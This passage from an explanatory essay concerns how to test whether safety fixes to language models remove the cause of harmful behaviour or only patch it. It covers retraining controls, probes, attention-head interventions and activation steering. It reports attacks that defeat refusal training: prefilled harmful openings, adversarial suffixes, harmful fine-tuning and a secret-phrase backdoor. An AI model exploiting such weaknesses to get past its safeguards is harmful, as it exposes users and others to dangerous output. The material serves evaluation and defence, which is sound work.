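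The deepened model does better in each column. But a tester who retrained the original with warm-up and the deepened model without it would get 44.8% and 53.9%, and would conclude that the deeper training had made things worse. The fixed model and the control need to be retrained on the same data, with the same learning rates and number of steps.

Retraining that is too gentle may not reactivate a cause that is still there. With too much retraining, the control catches up with the fixed model, so the tester should measure both often, starting in the first few steps.

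### Looking inside the model

The tests above all rely on the model's output. Researchers can also look for what is left of the cause in the model's activations and weights. If a fix is precise, switching off whatever it added shouldn't bring back the old behaviour, because nothing remains to produce it. If the fix is shallow, the old behaviour should return, as counting did when Jain and colleagues deleted a few neurons from their small models.

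Many investigators start with probes, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't act on. Zhang and colleagues found that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 often failed to refuse harmful requests, even when they inserted the marker that made better-trained models refuse. Yet a probe on its activations could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones almost perfectly. A probe can also miss information that the model does act on. Fang and colleagues attached a classifier to the final layer of a model and trained it on about 11,000 harmless and harmful instructions. It reliably separated ordinary harmless requests from openly harmful ones, but when a harmful answer had already begun, it often rated the input as harmless or uncertain. For this reason, the researchers had put their deepened model behind the classifier. Without the deepened model, the harmful-response rate on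 such inputs rose from between 3% and 6% to about 40%.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) argues that checking whether a model encodes dangerous concepts and counting its refusals both miss the step in between, where the model turns what it has detected into behavior. A shallow fix may change only that step, so a probe that finds the concept gives little information about the fix.

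Causal interventions address the question more directly, because the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect. Hu and colleagues used one to find out whether refusals depend on reasoning about harm. They placed a probe on every attention head (a component that relates the tokens of a text to one another) in several chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes for distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones were nearly always right, even in the earliest layers. Probes for distinguishing true answers from false ones in reasoning problems were right about half the time in the first 11 layers, no better than guessing, and a little over 60% of the time in later layers.

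The researchers then switched off the 10% of attention heads in the first 11 layers whose reasoning probes had done best. Afterwards, the reasoning probes were at chance accuracy throughout the model, while the safety probes stayed close to 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful, which would explain why disguised requests get through.

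The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only in part. Telling unsafe answers from safe ones isn't the same as refusing, although the researchers report that benchmark tests of the altered models pointed the same way. They also picked the heads from layers where the reasoning probes did hardly better than guessing, so the ranking of heads may have been mostly noise. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the selected heads matter more than others. A refusal based on simple recognition could still be dependable if the recognition worked in every context. The best evidence that it doesn't is behavioural, such as the results in other languages.

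A stronger causal test checks whether a component is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces refusals and political censorship in nine models from six laboratories to a similar mechanism. One attention head reads what the model has detected and triggers other heads, which amplify the signal towards refusal. The triggering head was necessary, because replacing its activity with activity from a harmless prompt weakened the refusal. It was also sufficient, because its activity from a sensitive prompt produced a refusal where there would have been none. A component that passes only one of these tests might be a bystander or one contributor among many.

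Nguyen and colleagues used interventions to compare their three training methods and found that all three taught the model to refuse, but by different internal means. They ran each model on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied internal states from one run to the other, much as in causal tracing, to see which components affected refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After training with written reasoning, it came from one feed-forward block near the end of the network, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the influence was spread over many feed-forward blocks.

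The model's design mattered as well. In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward blocks dominated regardless of the method. By contrast, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a 2026 ICML paper, finds that the training recipe, not the architecture, determines how concentrated refusal is. This disagreement matters when testing a fix, because a search that found the right component in one model may look in the wrong place in the next.

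Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and safety behaviour that small, local edits can correct. None of the methods had all three. The properties may conflict partly by definition, because spreading refusal over many components makes it unlikely that editing any one of them will correct it. They also write that internal structure predicts weaknesses that standard behavioural tests can't detect. But they confirmed those weaknesses with StrongREJECT, which is a behavioural test, so the internal analysis is mainly useful for explaining the weaknesses and deciding where to look for more.

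Their experiments also show how interventions go wrong:

- When they pushed one attention head of the fine-tuned Gemma model towards refusal, harmful responses hardly fell. They think the other heads, which had similar effects, made up for the change. A tester could wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in refusal.
- When they pushed all of a layer's activity towards refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and at twice the strength to zero. A model in that state can't give a useful harmful answer either, so a drop in harmful responses would prove nothing.
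- Two runs of the same Gemma model, with the same settings, disagreed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, which it refused in one run and answered in the other. An intervention that shifts refusals by a few percentage points may therefore have done nothing at all.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a subtler problem. Researchers often steer a model by adding a single fixed direction to its activations, and this produces much the same behaviour whatever the underlying mechanism. So steering can work equally well on two models whose fixes differ. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only models with 8 or 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and such mechanisms may look different in those larger models.

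### Training on the test

Any of these tests becomes much less useful if it is made part of the training. The deepened Llama model had practised on openings of up to 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues tested it with new requests, but with openings of only 5 to 40 tokens. The model may have learned to abandon a harmful course at any point in a response, or it may have kept its stock refusals and learned to break off only when the first hundred tokens look bad. Both would produce the rates in the table.

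Qi and colleagues didn't have access to Meta's training data, so they trained the finished chat model further on their own examples, an arrangement they call "inherently sub-optimal". Training it this way makes a second patch more likely. The decline at 500 tokens also looks more like a patch than a general ability.

The deepened model also did better on other tests, though by varying amounts. It had never trained against requests to which an automated search had added a misleading string of text, but its harmful-response rate on them was 18.4%, half the original model's 36.5%. When the researchers varied the settings for random sampling and kept the worst response, the deepened model's rate was 11.3% on one set of requests, compared with 54.9% for the original, and 1.0% on another, compared with 84.3%. So the training carried over to tests it hadn't included, which a patch for one kind of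 test wouldn't have done.

The benefit of the deeper training carried over much less to harmful retraining. The deepened model's rate was 55.2% after training on harmful examples. After the secret-phrase training, its rate with the phrase present was 80.0%, compared with 90.9% for the original model. Lyu and colleagues found in 2026 that protecting the start of a response does not protect the rest of it. On this evidence, the deeper training reached further than the original training but left much of the cause in place.

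Internal tests can mislead developers in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse without depending on the direction associated with refusal, by randomly removing it from the models' activations during training. A model trained this way should pass a test that removes the direction, so passing that test is weak evidence that the fix is deep.

Suppose a precise fix passes a given kind of test with probability 0.9 and a shallow one with probability 0.3 (invented numbers again). A pass then triples the odds that the fix is precise rather than shallow. If training included that kind of test, the shallow fix would also pass with probability of about 0.9, so a pass would leave the odds about the same. Two passes on kinds of test that training left out would multiply the odds by nine, provided the tests fail for unrelated reasons.

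It therefore helps to keep at least one kind of test out of training entirely, rather than withholding only some examples of a kind the model has practised. The drawback is that training on the withheld test might have improved the model. A sensible compromise is to train on everything that seems useful and then have a new test written, ideally by people who didn't work on the fix.

| Test | Result expected of a precise fix | Result expected of a shallow fix | Main source of error |
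|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a response already gone wrong | The rate stays low however long the opening is | The rate jumps after a few tokens, or beyond the lengths used in training | Models tend to continue any text in the way it has begun |
| Changing the context | The rate stays low in every wording, language and format | The rate is low near the training examples and higher elsewhere | Testers can't try cues they haven't thought of |
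| Retraining against a control | The behaviour returns no faster than in a model that never had it | The behaviour returns much faster than in the control | Learning rate and warm-up change the result, and a good control is rare |
| Looking inside the model | Switching off what the fix added doesn't bring the behaviour back | The behaviour returns | Other components compensate, and probes find information the model doesn't use |
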